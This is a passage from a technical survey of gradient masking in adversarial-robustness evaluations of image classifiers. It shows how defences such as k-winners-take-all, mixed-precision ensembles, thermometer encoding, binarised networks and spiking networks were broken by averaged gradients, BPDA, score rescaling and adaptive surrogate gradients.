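$$l \ge \Omega\left(\frac{m}{\gamma\beta} \log \frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\right)$$

then, with probability at least $1 - 2^{-m}$, the set of active units changes for every other input whose squared distance from $x$, measured at right angles to $x$, is at least $\beta \|x\|^2$. (The distance is at right angles because multiplying the whole input by a positive constant leaves the ranking of the units unchanged.) A wider layer satisfies the condition for a smaller $\beta$, so in wide layers even a slight change to the image crosses a jump. Keeping fewer units has two opposite effects: it makes the jumps rarer but larger. In their experiments robust accuracy was highest when $\gamma$ was near 0.1.

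Such a jagged network can still be trained by following a gradient, because the jumps are dense as the image changes but sparse as the weights change. The paper's other theorem shows that in a wide enough layer with random weights, different training images activate almost entirely separate sets of units, so training can adjust the weights for one image with little effect on the others. A weight update may still cause a jump for a few images, but this barely changes the training loss, which sums over all the training images.

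Xiao and colleagues also considered the standard way to attack such defences, which is to use a surrogate gradient. They knew of no smooth function close enough to theirs to supply such a gradient, and they argued that the errors of any approximation would build up from layer to layer until the attack failed.

On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255), an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 0% under attack. The same network with k-winners-take-all kept 13.1%, but its accuracy on clean images was 3.6 points lower. With adversarial training, in which the network learns from PGD examples, the k-winners-take-all network kept 50.7% (critics of the defence cite 50.0%), compared with 43.6% for the network with the rectifier. The accuracies under attack are the lowest from four gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps.

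To test for masking, Xiao and colleagues made adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network. On these examples, the plain network kept 71.2% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 67.2%, both higher than under white-box attack. They took this as a sign that their defence lacked the weakness of earlier ones. But transferred examples are a weak test, even between copies of the same design, and Xiao and colleagues did not try an attack that queries the defended network and reads its scores.

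Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beware the Black-Box* that a network that masks its gradients may resist an attacker with full access but not one with less. In cryptology, by contrast, a system that resists the first also resists the second. They tested nine recent defences, including k-winners-take-all, with attacks that never use the defended network's gradient. Seven of the nine improved on an undefended network by less than 25%.

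### How k-winners-take-all failed

Tramèr and colleagues objected to the same assumption with a thought experiment. Rounding the final scores of any undefended network extremely finely makes every gradient zero or undefined, so a naive gradient attack fails. Yet the network still makes practically the same decisions, so discontinuity alone need not remove any adversarial examples. The attacker can also recover the slope by comparing the outputs at two points a little way apart.

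Tramèr and colleagues first attacked k-winners-take-all with ordinary PGD, using 400 steps where Xiao and colleagues had used 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the gap between the true class's score and the next highest while changing a clean image very slightly in a random direction. The gap stayed roughly constant between sudden jumps. The largest change to the image in the plot was 0.1% of the pixel range, a third of one step in the original PGD attack, so each step went beyond the region where its gradient was accurate. They suggested that the jumps may even have created adversarial examples, because some could push a safely classified image over the decision boundary.

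They responded by measuring the slope over a much larger region. At each of 100 steps, they drew 20,000 random perturbations $\delta$ with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 8/255, equal to the attack's whole bound, and averaged the results into one direction. The plain ResNet-18's accuracy under attack fell from the claimed 13.1% to 0%, and the adversarially trained one's fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

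There is some doubt about what exactly they averaged. The text describes an attack that queries the network and compares outputs, which for $M$ perturbations in opposite pairs would normally mean

$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \left[L(x + \delta_j) - L(x - \delta_j)\right] \delta_j$$

where $L$ is the loss. The printed formula instead averages the gradients $\nabla L(x + \delta)$ and $\nabla L(x - \delta)$. For a smooth network the two estimates agree on average, but for a jagged one they can point in opposite directions. Imagine a loss that falls with slope -1 on stretches of length 0.1 and jumps up by 0.3 at the end of each. Every gradient on it is -1, and so is their average. But over a distance of 1 the loss falls by 1 and rises by ten jumps of 0.3, a net increase of 2. Only a comparison of outputs reveals the upward trend. The results prove that the adversarial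 examples exist in either case, but it matters to anyone who wants to repeat the attack on another discontinuous network.

Croce and Hein broke the defence separately with AutoAttack. One of its gradient attacks, which moves towards a linear approximation of the decision boundary, did not fool the network on any image. Square Attack, AutoAttack's random search, did best of the individual attacks, reducing accuracy to 20.44% with one run of 5,000 queries. AutoAttack as a whole reduced it to 18.50%. When they allowed Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts on 500 images, accuracy fell to 8.0%.

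The two teams attacked different adversarially trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues used the ResNet-18, and Croce and Hein used a DenseNet-121, for which Xiao and colleagues had claimed 52.4%. Even that network may not be the one originally tested, since its accuracy on clean images was 79.28% rather than the published 81.6%. The attacks also differed greatly in effort. In this table, an evaluation is one pass through the network, with or without a gradient, and the counts are the most an attack could use on one image.

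| Network with k-winners-take-all | Attack | Evaluations | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD by Xiao and colleagues | 40 | 51.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Averaging over random perturbations | 2,000,000 | 0.16% |
| DenseNet-121 | Best fixed-step PGD by Croce and Hein | 500 | 33.46% |
| DenseNet-121 | Square Attack, one run | 5,000 | 20.44% |
| DenseNet-121 | Square Attack, ten runs, 500 images | 100,000 | 8.0% |

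The gap between 0.16% and 8.0% therefore doesn't show that averaging is the better method. Averaging used 20 times as many evaluations on a different network, which may have been easier or harder to attack, and nobody has reported both attacks on the same network. Within each network the direction is clear, and on the DenseNet-121 accuracy was still falling when the queries ran out. Oddly, the best fixed step for PGD was twice the bound, which sends every pixel with a nonzero gradient to an edge of the allowed region at each step. Croce and Hein think that PGD with such a large step works as a kind of informed random search on networks like this one.

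The most damaging result for the defence is that it loses the benefit of adversarial training. In Croce and Hein's tests, an ordinary ResNet-18 with adversarial training kept 43.21% accuracy under the full AutoAttack, and no attack so far has brought well-trained networks of that kind near zero. With k-winners-take-all, the same sort of training left almost no accuracy under attack. Adversarial training works only if the attack inside it finds the inputs that the network needs to learn from. Xiao and colleagues used eight-step PGD for this, but their activation disrupts PGD, so the discontinuity hindered the training as well as the attacker.

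### Mixed precision and a majority vote

*EMPIR* (2020) combines networks of different precision into an ensemble. It assumes that low-precision networks are more robust and full-precision ones more accurate on clean images, so a vote among them might have both strengths. For CIFAR-10, the ensemble has one full-precision network, one with two-bit activations and four-bit weights, and one with two bits for both. It predicts the class with the most votes. *EMPIR* reports large gains in robustness on three image benchmarks under four attacks, with no loss of clean accuracy.

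Tramèr and colleagues expected the rounding to mask the gradients, but found that the original code already used a surrogate on the backward pass. They averaged the class probabilities of the three networks and ran PGD for 100 steps on the cross-entropy of the average. This objective is slightly wrong, because an attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks and the average also counts progress on the third. Even so, this first attempt reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a bound of 0.031.

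The original evaluation had reported 13.5% accuracy at a bound of 0.1, after 40 steps of PGD. The adversarial images that Tramèr and colleagues found within 0.031 also lie within this larger bound, so the true accuracy at 0.1 can't be above about 1.5% either. The original attack had missed adversarial examples for roughly one image in eight. Tramèr and colleagues broke the ensemble by using more steps and a simpler loss, without random search or a new estimate of the slope. This fits what Bernhard and colleagues saw with FGSM, where the surrogate worked fairly well through two-bit activations.

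### Rounding can enlarge a perturbation

The claim that rounding absorbs small changes is about the network itself, so a better attack doesn't settle it. Lin, Gan and Han tested the claim in *Defensive Quantization* (2019) by comparing the activations for clean and adversarial images before and after rounding. Rounding reduced small differences between the activations but increased differences above a certain size.

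Both effects follow from the two-bit rounding rule, which maps 0.40 and 0.45 to 1/3 but 0.51 to 2/3. Adding 0.05 to an activation of 0.40 therefore leaves the rounded value unchanged, while adding 0.11 changes the next layer's input by 1/3, about three times the original perturbation.

Adversarial perturbations tend to cross this threshold because, although small in the image, they grow as they pass through the layers, until they push activations into a different rounding interval. Each layer can then pass on a larger error than it received. Random noise of the same initial size would grow much less, because its effects on a unit mostly cancel. A quantised network can therefore be robust to such noise and still be easy to attack.

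Lin, Gan and Han still used rounding as a defence, but proposed to keep the perturbation small enough inside the network for rounding to remove it. They reported that activation quantisation then improves robustness. In that design, though, most of the protection comes from whatever limits the perturbation's growth between layers. A network whose layers do not amplify perturbations would be harder to attack even in full precision.

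### What the attacker pays

After these tests, the only part of the view that still holds is that discontinuity makes attacks take more computation. Forty steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 to 0% but left a ResNet-18 with k-winners-take-all at 13.3%, and the attack that then broke the k-winners-take-all network used up to 50,000 times as many evaluations per image. For binarised networks, Galloway and colleagues noted that 1,000 iterations of the Carlini and Wagner attack took about a hundred times as long as training the networks.

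Whether the extra computation protects a network depends on the attacker. An attacker with a copy of the network needs only computing time, and 2 million evaluations would take 200 seconds on a machine that evaluates 10,000 small images a second. That many queries would be impractical for an attacker who must send each one to someone else's server, but such an attacker cannot compute gradients anyway and would start with a method like Square Attack. Against that method, the network with k-winners-take-all was, if anything, less robust. After 5,000 queries, accuracy was 20.44% for the DenseNet-121 with k-winners-take-all and 53.32% for the ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18. The networks differ in more than their activations, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that jumps slow down an attacker who works from outputs.

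Slow attacks also make things harder for the defender, because adversarial training attacks every training image many times. If finding the adversarial examples of a jagged network takes thousands of evaluations, training against them is impractical, and a measured robust accuracy is more likely to be far too high.

A proof would be a different kind of evidence, because it holds however much effort an attacker makes. It would have to show that, for a given trained network and image, no input within the bound changes the label. The theorem on dense jumps proves much less. It describes a layer with random weights and guarantees that the active units change when the input moves, but it does not establish whether the label also changes.

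## The case for repairing the gradient

The averaging attack that broke k-winners-take-all used up to 2 million evaluations per image, whereas an ordinary PGD run uses 20 or 40. Some researchers argue that an attacker can usually keep the short run and replace only the part of the gradient calculation that fails. If a layer has no useful derivative, the attacker uses the derivative of a similar smooth function instead. If the loss is saturated, the attacker rescales the scores. Spiking networks already have a substitute derivative from training, so the attacker looks for a better one.

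### An exact forward pass and an approximate backward pass

Athalye and colleagues named their general method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). When a layer computes a function $h$ with no useful derivative, the attacker chooses a smooth function $s$ with $s(x) \approx h(x)$. The forward pass runs the network unchanged, and the backward pass replaces the derivative of $h$ with that of $s$.

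The simplest case is a defence that processes the image before an ordinary classifier $f$ sees it, for example by rounding each colour to fewer levels. The processed image looks much like the original, so the identity function can serve as the stand-in. Its derivative is 1, which gives

$$\nabla_x f(h(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = h(x)}$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the undefended classifier at the rounded image and applies the step to the unrounded one. This is the straight-through estimator again, now with respect to the input instead of the weights. Athalye and colleagues used it against colour rounding and JPEG compression, two of the five image transformations in a defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Two of the others were both random and non-differentiable, so for these they also averaged over the randomness. Accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest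 of the five.

The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another. An attacker who does this is attacking a different, smoother network and hoping that the result transfers. If the forward pass is exact, every gradient starts from values that the real network produced, and the attacker can check at each step whether the real network has made an error. The attack needs more steps, because each one is slightly wrong and the errors have to average out. Athalye and colleagues allowed between 100 and 10,000 steps.

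### Thermometer encoding

Their clearest example of a discrete network is thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each colour value $x$ between 0 and 1 with a row of $l$ bits:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, the encoding turns 0.66 into 1111110000. Its designers hoped to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. Ordinary PGD cannot run on such a network, so they built an attack that works directly on the bits. On CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.031, accuracy under this attack was 50% with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added.

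Athalye and colleagues suspected masking because examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the 80% to 67%. For their own attack they used the stand-in

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\; 0),\; 1)$$

Rounding the stand-in up gives the true bit. (The published formula rounds down, which would set every bit to 0.) The stand-in's derivative is 1 for each bit that is on and 0 for the rest, so for a pixel at 0.66, the backward pass adds up the network's derivatives with respect to the first six bits.

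That is a crude guide to the effect of changing the pixel. Brightening it past 0.7 would switch on the seventh bit, which the sum leaves out, and darkening it to 0.6 would switch off only the sixth. With a bound of 0.031, the pixel can reach neither threshold, so no permitted change has any effect. A bit can change only if the pixel's value is within 0.031 of one of the nine usable thresholds, which is true for just over half of the range.

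The attack still worked, cutting accuracy without adversarial training to 1% at half the usual bound of 0.031 and to 0% at the full bound. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for Mądry and colleagues' unencoded, adversarially trained network. The encoding made adversarial training less useful because the network learned only from examples from the designers' weaker attack.

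### When the stand-in misleads

The gradient of a smooth stand-in can also point the wrong way. Suppose two hidden units fire when their inputs exceed zero, and their inputs are currently -0.1 and -5. The margin falls by 1 if the first unit fires and rises by 3 if the second does. Brightening a pixel raises both inputs equally, but the bound limits the rise to 0.5, so only the first unit can fire.

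The attacker should brighten the pixel, because a rise of just over 0.1 makes the first unit fire and the second unit is out of reach. But the straight-through estimator gives both units a derivative of 1, so the estimated slope of the margin is $-1 + 3 = 2$. The attacker therefore darkens the pixel, which has no effect. A substitute derivative that is nonzero only within a distance of 1 from the threshold would be zero for the second unit and give the right direction. One that is nonzero only within 0.05 would be zero for both units and give no direction.

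*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tests classifiers that imitate how the eye samples an image. It compares PGD using the true gradient with PGD using a stand-in, which replaces part of the sampling with the identity on the backward pass. On the two images tested, the true gradient always did better. The paper takes this as a sign that its models do not mask their gradients. That conclusion is too strong, because the identity may be a poor approximation of this kind of sampling, and a better stand-in could still beat the true gradient.

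The backward pass that comes with a network can be the wrong one for computing an attack. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (Lin and Sengupta, 2025) studies networks trained without ordinary backpropagation. One such training method, feedback alignment, sends the error backwards through fixed random matrices instead of through the network's own weights. The network can still learn this way, but an attacker who reuses this backward pass gets a direction that depends on the random matrices, which makes the network look robust.

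Lin and Sengupta repair the gradient by copying the trained weights into a second network with the same layout and an ordinary backward pass. The attacker computes gradients on this copy and uses them to attack the original. They report much stronger attacks on all their benchmark datasets, for both spiking and non-spiking networks. Since the two networks compute the same outputs, the earlier robustness came from the attack code.

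### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling multiplies all the scores by a positive number $\beta$ before the softmax. The network's decisions stay the same, so the adversarial set does not change.

The gradient does change. Gupta and Ajanthan write it as the error signal times the Jacobian, as before, but with $\beta$ in two places:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \psi(\beta)\, \beta J, \qquad \psi(\beta) = p(\beta) - y$$

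Here $p(\beta)$ is the list of class probabilities after scaling, and $y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The factor $\beta$ in front of $J$ changes only the gradient's length, which PGD ignores when it takes signs. The $\beta$ inside the error signal matters more. Writing the product out for a true class $c$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \beta \sum_{k \neq c} p_k(\beta)\, \nabla_x (z_k - z_c)$$

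so the attack follows a weighted mixture of directions, one towards each rival class. If one rival's score is 3 higher than another's, its weight is about 20 times as large at $\beta = 1$ but only 1.35 times as large at $\beta = 0.1$. A large $\beta$ thus sends the attack towards the leading rival, and a small one spreads its effort over all of them. When the gaps between scores are so large that the weights round to zero, a smaller $\beta$ also brings them back.

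Simply picking a small $\beta$ can weaken the attack. On an adversarially trained full-precision ResNet-18, plain PGD reduced accuracy to 48.73%, while PGD with $\beta = 0.1$ reduced it only to 61.27%. The small $\beta$ probably directed the attack towards classes whose scores were too low to overtake the true class.

Gupta and Ajanthan offer two ways to choose the scalar. One uses the singular values of the Jacobian, which measure how much a small change to the input grows or shrinks on its way to the scores along each of a set of perpendicular directions. It sets $\beta$ to one over their mean, estimated from 100 test images, so that an average change keeps its size. A cap then ensures that the probability of the true class stays at least $\rho$ below 1. With $d$ classes and a difference $\gamma$ between the highest and lowest scores, it is enough that

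$$\beta < \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \frac{(d-1)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

This bound covers the worst case, in which every rival class has the lowest score. With ten classes and the paper's value of $\rho = 0.01$, the logarithm is 6.79, so $\beta$ must be below 0.068 if the scores span 100 points.

The idea of keeping singular values near 1 comes from research on training, where the gradient's length determines how far the weights move. It is less obviously relevant to an attack that uses only the gradient's signs. Gupta and Ajanthan also tested a version that sets $\beta$ from the cap alone, and with $\rho = 10^{-5}$ this reduced the accuracy of a weight-binarised ResNet-18 to 0.00%. The useful part of the rule in that test seems to be bringing the scores into a reasonable range.

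The other method chooses $\beta$ for each image by maximising the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. This norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The reasoning is that a large Hessian makes the gradient respond to small changes in the input. The Hessian is zero at $\beta = 0$, where the loss no longer depends on the input, and close to zero at very large $\beta$, where the softmax saturates, so the best value lies in between.

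A two-class case shows where. In a piecewise linear network, the Jacobian is constant within each region, and for a gap $\Delta$ between the true class and its rival $r$ the norm reduces to

$$\beta^2\, p_c(\beta)\, p_r(\beta)\, \|\nabla_x (z_c - z_r)\|^2$$

The last factor does not depend on $\beta$. The rest is largest when $\beta\Delta \tanh(\beta\Delta/2) = 2$, which gives $\beta\Delta \approx 2.4$. The method therefore rescales any original gap to about 2.4, where the true class has a probability of about 92%. With more classes there is no such simple formula, so Gupta and Ajanthan try 100 values of $\beta$ before the first step and keep the best one for the whole run. Generating one FGSM example took them 0.015 seconds without scaling, 0.016 with the Jacobian rule and 0.093 with the Hessian rule.

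### What scaling did to binarised networks

Gupta and Ajanthan's main test used the same settings as their earlier PGD results on CIFAR-10, with one random start. They attacked some networks with binary weights alone and others with binary weights and activations.

| Binarised network | Accuracy after PGD | PGD scaled by the Jacobian rule | PGD scaled by the Hessian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, ResNet-18 | 26.98% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
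| Weights only, VGG-16 | 47.32% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Weights only, ResNet-50 | 43.14% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Weights only, DenseNet-121 | 9.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Weights only, MobileNet-V2 | 26.86% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Weights and activations, ResNet-18 | 8.57% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Weights and activations, VGG-16 | 78.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Weights and activations, ResNet-50 | 0.49% | 0.23% | 0.45% |
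| Weights and activations, DenseNet-121 | 0.81% | 0.10% | 0.18% |

On the fully binarised VGG-16, twenty runs of PGD left 59.26% accuracy, while one run with scaling left 0.01%. So nearly every image had an adversarial example within the bound, and PGD had been missing most of them. Scaling helps from the first step. On the same network, FGSM left 79.92% accuracy without scaling and about 16% with it.

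Gupta and Ajanthan had already seen signs of masking, and further checks on the weight-binarised ResNet-18 rule out simpler remedies. Twenty restarts lowered its accuracy from 26.98% to only 17.91%, and no step size brought it to zero. One would expect this if the gradient itself was damaged.

They argue that scaling helps by making zero entries of the gradient nonzero. Their measurements support this for the weight-binarised ResNet-18 but not for the fully binarised one. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image have a nonzero gradient, the vector of gradient signs has a Euclidean length of about 55.4. On the weight-binarised network, scaling raised the average length from 43.9 to 55.5, so many entries had been zero. On the fully binarised network, the average was already 55.5 before scaling. The attack was already changing every value there, presumably many of them in the wrong direction,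 so scaling must have helped by changing signs.

Binarisation does not always cause gradient masking. Plain PGD reduced the accuracy of two of the fully binarised networks in the table to below 1%. Fully binarised networks are hard to train on ImageNet, so designers usually keep the first and last layers in full precision and add scaling factors to the layers between. Gupta and Ajanthan report that these partly binarised networks showed no masking and that ordinary FGSM and PGD fooled them completely. This fits Galloway and colleagues' finding that a learned scaling factor removed the apparent robustness of binary networks on MNIST. In both cases the size of the scores seems to matter more than the coarseness of the weights.

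Scaling helped much less against adversarially trained networks. It lowered the accuracy of the full-precision ResNet-18 from 48.73% to 47.17% with the Jacobian rule and 48.54% with the Hessian rule. On three weight-binarised versions, the better of the two rules lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 2 points more than PGD did, to between 39% and 42%. Adversarial training had apparently given these networks gradients that needed little repair. Gupta and Ajanthan also tried scaled PGD inside adversarial training and found that it did about as well as plain PGD. They attribute this to the random weights at the start of training, which already pass signals well.

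Multiplying the Jacobian by any scalar $\beta$ leaves a zero singular value at zero. Gupta and Ajanthan acknowledge this limit and say that it did not arise in practice. In their fully binarised networks, though, the Jacobian came from the straight-through estimator, so the attack depended on a reasonable approximation of the Jacobian as well as on the scaling.

### Spiking networks and the shape of the surrogate

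For spiking networks, the choice of stand-in for the true derivative matters more than anything else. A spiking unit accumulates input as its membrane potential, which leaks away over time and resets after each pulse, or spike. A spiking image classifier usually receives the same image for several time steps, often four or eight, and combines its outputs across them. Every route from a pixel to the output passes through spikes, so the true derivative is zero almost everywhere.

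Training replaces the derivative of each spike with a surrogate, a bump-shaped function centred on the threshold, and the usual attack reuses this surrogate. The chain rule multiplies surrogate derivatives across layers and time steps, so small errors in one unit can have a large effect on the input gradient.

An alternative, the rate gradient approximation attack (2023), differentiates the loss through units' average firing rates instead of individual spikes. A unit that fires in three of four time steps, for example, has a rate of 0.75. Small changes to the input tend to change these rates more gradually than they change individual spikes. Using rates simplifies the calculation but discards spike timing.

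*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 19 surrogates from earlier work: five triangular bumps, five rectangular ones, six exponential ones and three other approximations. The attack runs separately with each surrogate and counts as successful on an image if any run fools the network. The table shows some of the results for FGSM at a bound of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.4% of clean images correctly.

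| Stand-in for the spike's derivative | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Identity (straight-through) | 85.78% |
| Rectangle of width 0.25 | 85.47% |
| Rectangle of width 1 | 46.51% |
| Average firing rates | 42.80% |
| Triangle used in training | 38.79% |
| Best exponential bump | 34.29% |
| All 19, with the best result for each image | 27.8% |

Every row uses the same network and the same bound, but someone who tried only the straight-through estimator would have concluded that the network was almost immune. The widest and narrowest stand-ins in the table fail for the reasons given in the two-unit example. The height of the bump also matters. One exponential bump left 68% accuracy at a height of 0.3 and 78% at a height of 1. In a simple layered network, the height would scale the whole gradient equally and leave the signs that FGSM uses unchanged. In a spiking network, some routes through time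 pass through more spikes than others, so a taller bump gives those routes more weight.

On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the full set also beat the rate-based attack. With ten PGD steps at 4/255, the full set reduced accuracy to 9.2% on a network with 90% of its connections removed, while the rate-based attack reduced it to 15.7%. The comparison is uneven because the full set had 19 runs and the rate-based attack had one.

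### A surrogate that adapts to each unit

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, give every unit its own surrogate and adjust it during the attack. They consider surrogates $g$ that are symmetric, never increase away from the threshold and have a total area of 1. If $u$ is the distance of a unit's potential from its threshold, they measure how far the gradient has vanished by

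$$G(u) = \int_{-|u|}^{|u|} g(t)\, dt$$

$G$ is the share of the bump's area that lies closer to the threshold than the unit does. It is 0 for a unit at the threshold and close to 1 for a unit far into the tail. For the true derivative of a spike, $G$ is 1 everywhere except at the threshold.

Their theorem states that $G$ is concave for $u \ge 0$, meaning that it rises ever more slowly. The proof is short: the slope of $G$ is $2g(u)$, and $g$ never increases as $u$ grows. For a concave function, the average of the outputs is at most the output at the average input. Now let a sharpness $\alpha$ make the bump narrower and taller, so that the vanishing degree at distance $|u|$ becomes $G(\alpha|u|)$. To keep its average at or below a chosen limit $A$, it is enough that

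$$\alpha \le \frac{G^{-1}(A)}{\mathbb{E}|u|}$$

where $\mathbb{E}|u|$ is the unit's average distance from the threshold during the attack. Wang and colleagues use the largest permitted value, because a sharper bump is closer to the real spike. Their default bump is the derivative of an arctangent,

$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right]}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{2}{\pi\, \mathbb{E}|u|} \tan\left(\frac{\pi A}{2}\right)$$

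At $A = 0.87$, a value from one of the paper's illustrations, the sharpness is about 3.07 divided by the average distance. The two units in the earlier example, at distances 0.1 and 5, would get sharpnesses of about 31 and 0.6. If the units stay at those distances, their surrogate derivatives are 0.63 and 0.013. The estimated slope of the margin is then $-0.63 + 3 \times 0.013$, or about -0.59, which has the right sign. The rule works here because it gives less weight to units that are far from firing.

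During an attack, the average distance is not known in advance. The adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG) estimates it at every step $k$ from two running averages, one of the distance and one of how much the distance varies:

$$M_k = 0.9\,M_{k-1} + 0.1\,|u_k|$$

$$D_k = 0.9\,D_{k-1} + 0.1\,\big|\,|u_k| - M_k\,\big|$$

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\omega}{M_k + 1.5\,D_k}$$

The constant $\omega$ is $G^{-1}(A)$. Each unit has its own averages for each image and time step of the network. The term with $D_k$ makes the bump a little wider for units whose potential varies a lot, which guards against underestimating the distance.

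The theorem controls the average vanishing degree of each unit but does not show whether the resulting gradient leads to an adversarial example. The best limit $A$ also has to be found by trial and error. Wang and colleagues tried values between 0.82 and 0.90 and reported the most successful, though they found the exact choice made little difference.

Their second algorithm, stable adaptive projected gradient descent (SA-PGD), changes how the attack moves. It keeps a running direction $m$ and a running record $v$ of the squared gradient $g_k$ at each pixel:

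$$m_k = 0.5\,m_{k-1} + \frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|_1}, \qquad v_k = 0.8\,v_{k-1} + \frac{g_k^2}{\|g_k^2\|_1}$$

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\left(x_k + \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{m_k}{\sqrt{v_k}}\,\eta_k,\; -\eta_k,\; \eta_k\right)\right)$$

A small constant in the denominator, left out here, prevents division by zero. A pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign has a small $m$ relative to $v$, so it moves less. The clip limits each pixel's move to $\eta_k$, which shrinks during the run on the same schedule as in Auto-PGD, an attack that adapts its step size.

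Wang and colleagues say the clip is why the method outperforms a similar attack without it. But the clip would rarely take effect in the published formula. If all 3,072 gradient values have the same size and keep their signs, $m_k/\sqrt{v_k}$ settles at about 0.016, so each pixel moves by less than 2% of $\eta_k$. The advantage may come from these shorter moves, unless the released code scales the sums differently.

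### How much the new attack lowers robustness claims

Wang and colleagues trained spiking networks with four published methods: standard adversarial training, two versions with an added penalty (RAT and SR), and TRADES, which penalises differences between predictions on clean and altered images. They ran 100 attack steps at a bound of 8/255. The table gives attack success rates, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack. All columns except the last use Auto-PGD. The "rates and timing" attack combines firing rates with spike timing, and CIFAR10-DVS is a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera.

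| Dataset and training | Firing rates (2023) | Rates and timing | Surrogate from training | ASSG | ASSG with SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 63.94% | 77.22% | 75.38% | 84.06% | 88.44% |
| CIFAR-10, RAT | 61.05% | 73.15% | 70.81% | 81.49% | 86.44% |
| CIFAR-10, SR | 52.62% | 65.77% | 60.82% | 73.76% | 77.00% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 56.97% | 70.63% | 66.27% | 75.91% | 79.56% |
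| CIFAR-100, standard | 82.50% | 89.88% | 88.22% | 91.60% | 93.19% |
| CIFAR-100, RAT | 77.28% | 84.77% | 83.33% | 87.73% | 89.64% |
| CIFAR-100, SR | 77.80% | 85.09% | 82.84% | 86.18% | 87.68% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 78.99% | 86.07% | 84.27% | 87.57% | 89.22% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, standard | 32.10% | 35.40% | 36.10% | 47.00% | 49.10% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, RAT | 30.20% | 34.00% | 35.20% | 42.50% | 44.60% |
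| CIFAR10-DVS, SR | 31.40% | 34.50% | 36.30% | 42.50% | 43.60% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, TRADES | 30.70% | 34.00% | 34.20% | 36.20% | 36.80% |

For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the share of images that survived the attack fell from 24.6% with the surrogate used in training to 11.6% with both new methods. For RAT, it fell from 29.2% to 13.6%. These results cast doubt on the robustness earlier papers claimed for the recipes, but they do not replace any particular published number, because Wang and colleagues did not attack the original networks.

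They also contradict earlier claims about two attacks. On the CIFAR datasets, the rate-based attack of 2023 and a more recent surrogate method both did worse than the plain surrogate used in training, although their original papers reported the opposite. Wang and colleagues point out that those papers used only ten PGD steps. An attack that raises the loss quickly at first can look better after ten steps and fall behind later.

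The correction was largest for a network of parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset and combine information from all time steps at once. Attacks using the surrogate from training fooled it on 78.49% of images, similar to their result on the standard network. ASSG with SA-PGD fooled it on 98.56%, so almost all of its apparent robustness was false.

A well-chosen fixed surrogate provides much of the benefit of an adaptive one. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, SA-PGD succeeded on 75.11% of images with the surrogate from training, 84.04% with a fixed arctangent surrogate at one well-chosen sharpness, and 88.44% with ASSG, which adapts. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from choosing a better fixed surrogate. An attacker with limited time could get most of the improvement by trying several sharpness values, which is close to what Schmolli and colleagues do.

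The benefit of SA-PGD also depends on the surrogate. It added more than 4 points to ASSG on the standard CIFAR-10 network but slightly lowered the result with the surrogate used in training. When the network turned each image into random spikes, the older attack that combines rates with timing beat ASSG, 63.60% to 62.84%. Adapting the surrogate takes modestly more time and memory. For 100 steps on 256 images, ASSG took 15.4 seconds, against 11.3 for the surrogate used in training, and used about 40% more memory.

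Adversarial training for spiking networks typically uses five to ten PGD steps with the ordinary surrogate. Wang and colleagues suggest, based on their results, that these steps find examples far weaker than the worst ones. The network then learns to resist weak attacks, as the network with thermometer encoding did.

### A repaired gradient is still local

There is strong evidence that masked gradients caused the earlier failures. On the binarised networks, a change that left every prediction the same reduced accuracy under attack from as high as 78% to almost zero. But even a perfect gradient only describes how the network behaves near one point, and it can lead away from the only adversarial inputs, as in the one-dimensional example with the shallower right pocket.

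Repair can also fail for reasons that are hard to identify from the result. Athalye and colleagues studied Defense-GAN, which uses an image generator to replace each MNIST digit with a similar generated one before classifying it. They found adversarial digits among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real defence finds replacements by an inexact search, which altered many of these digits so that they no longer fooled the classifier. BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images. The other 55% may include images with no adversarial example and many on which the stand-in was too inaccurate.

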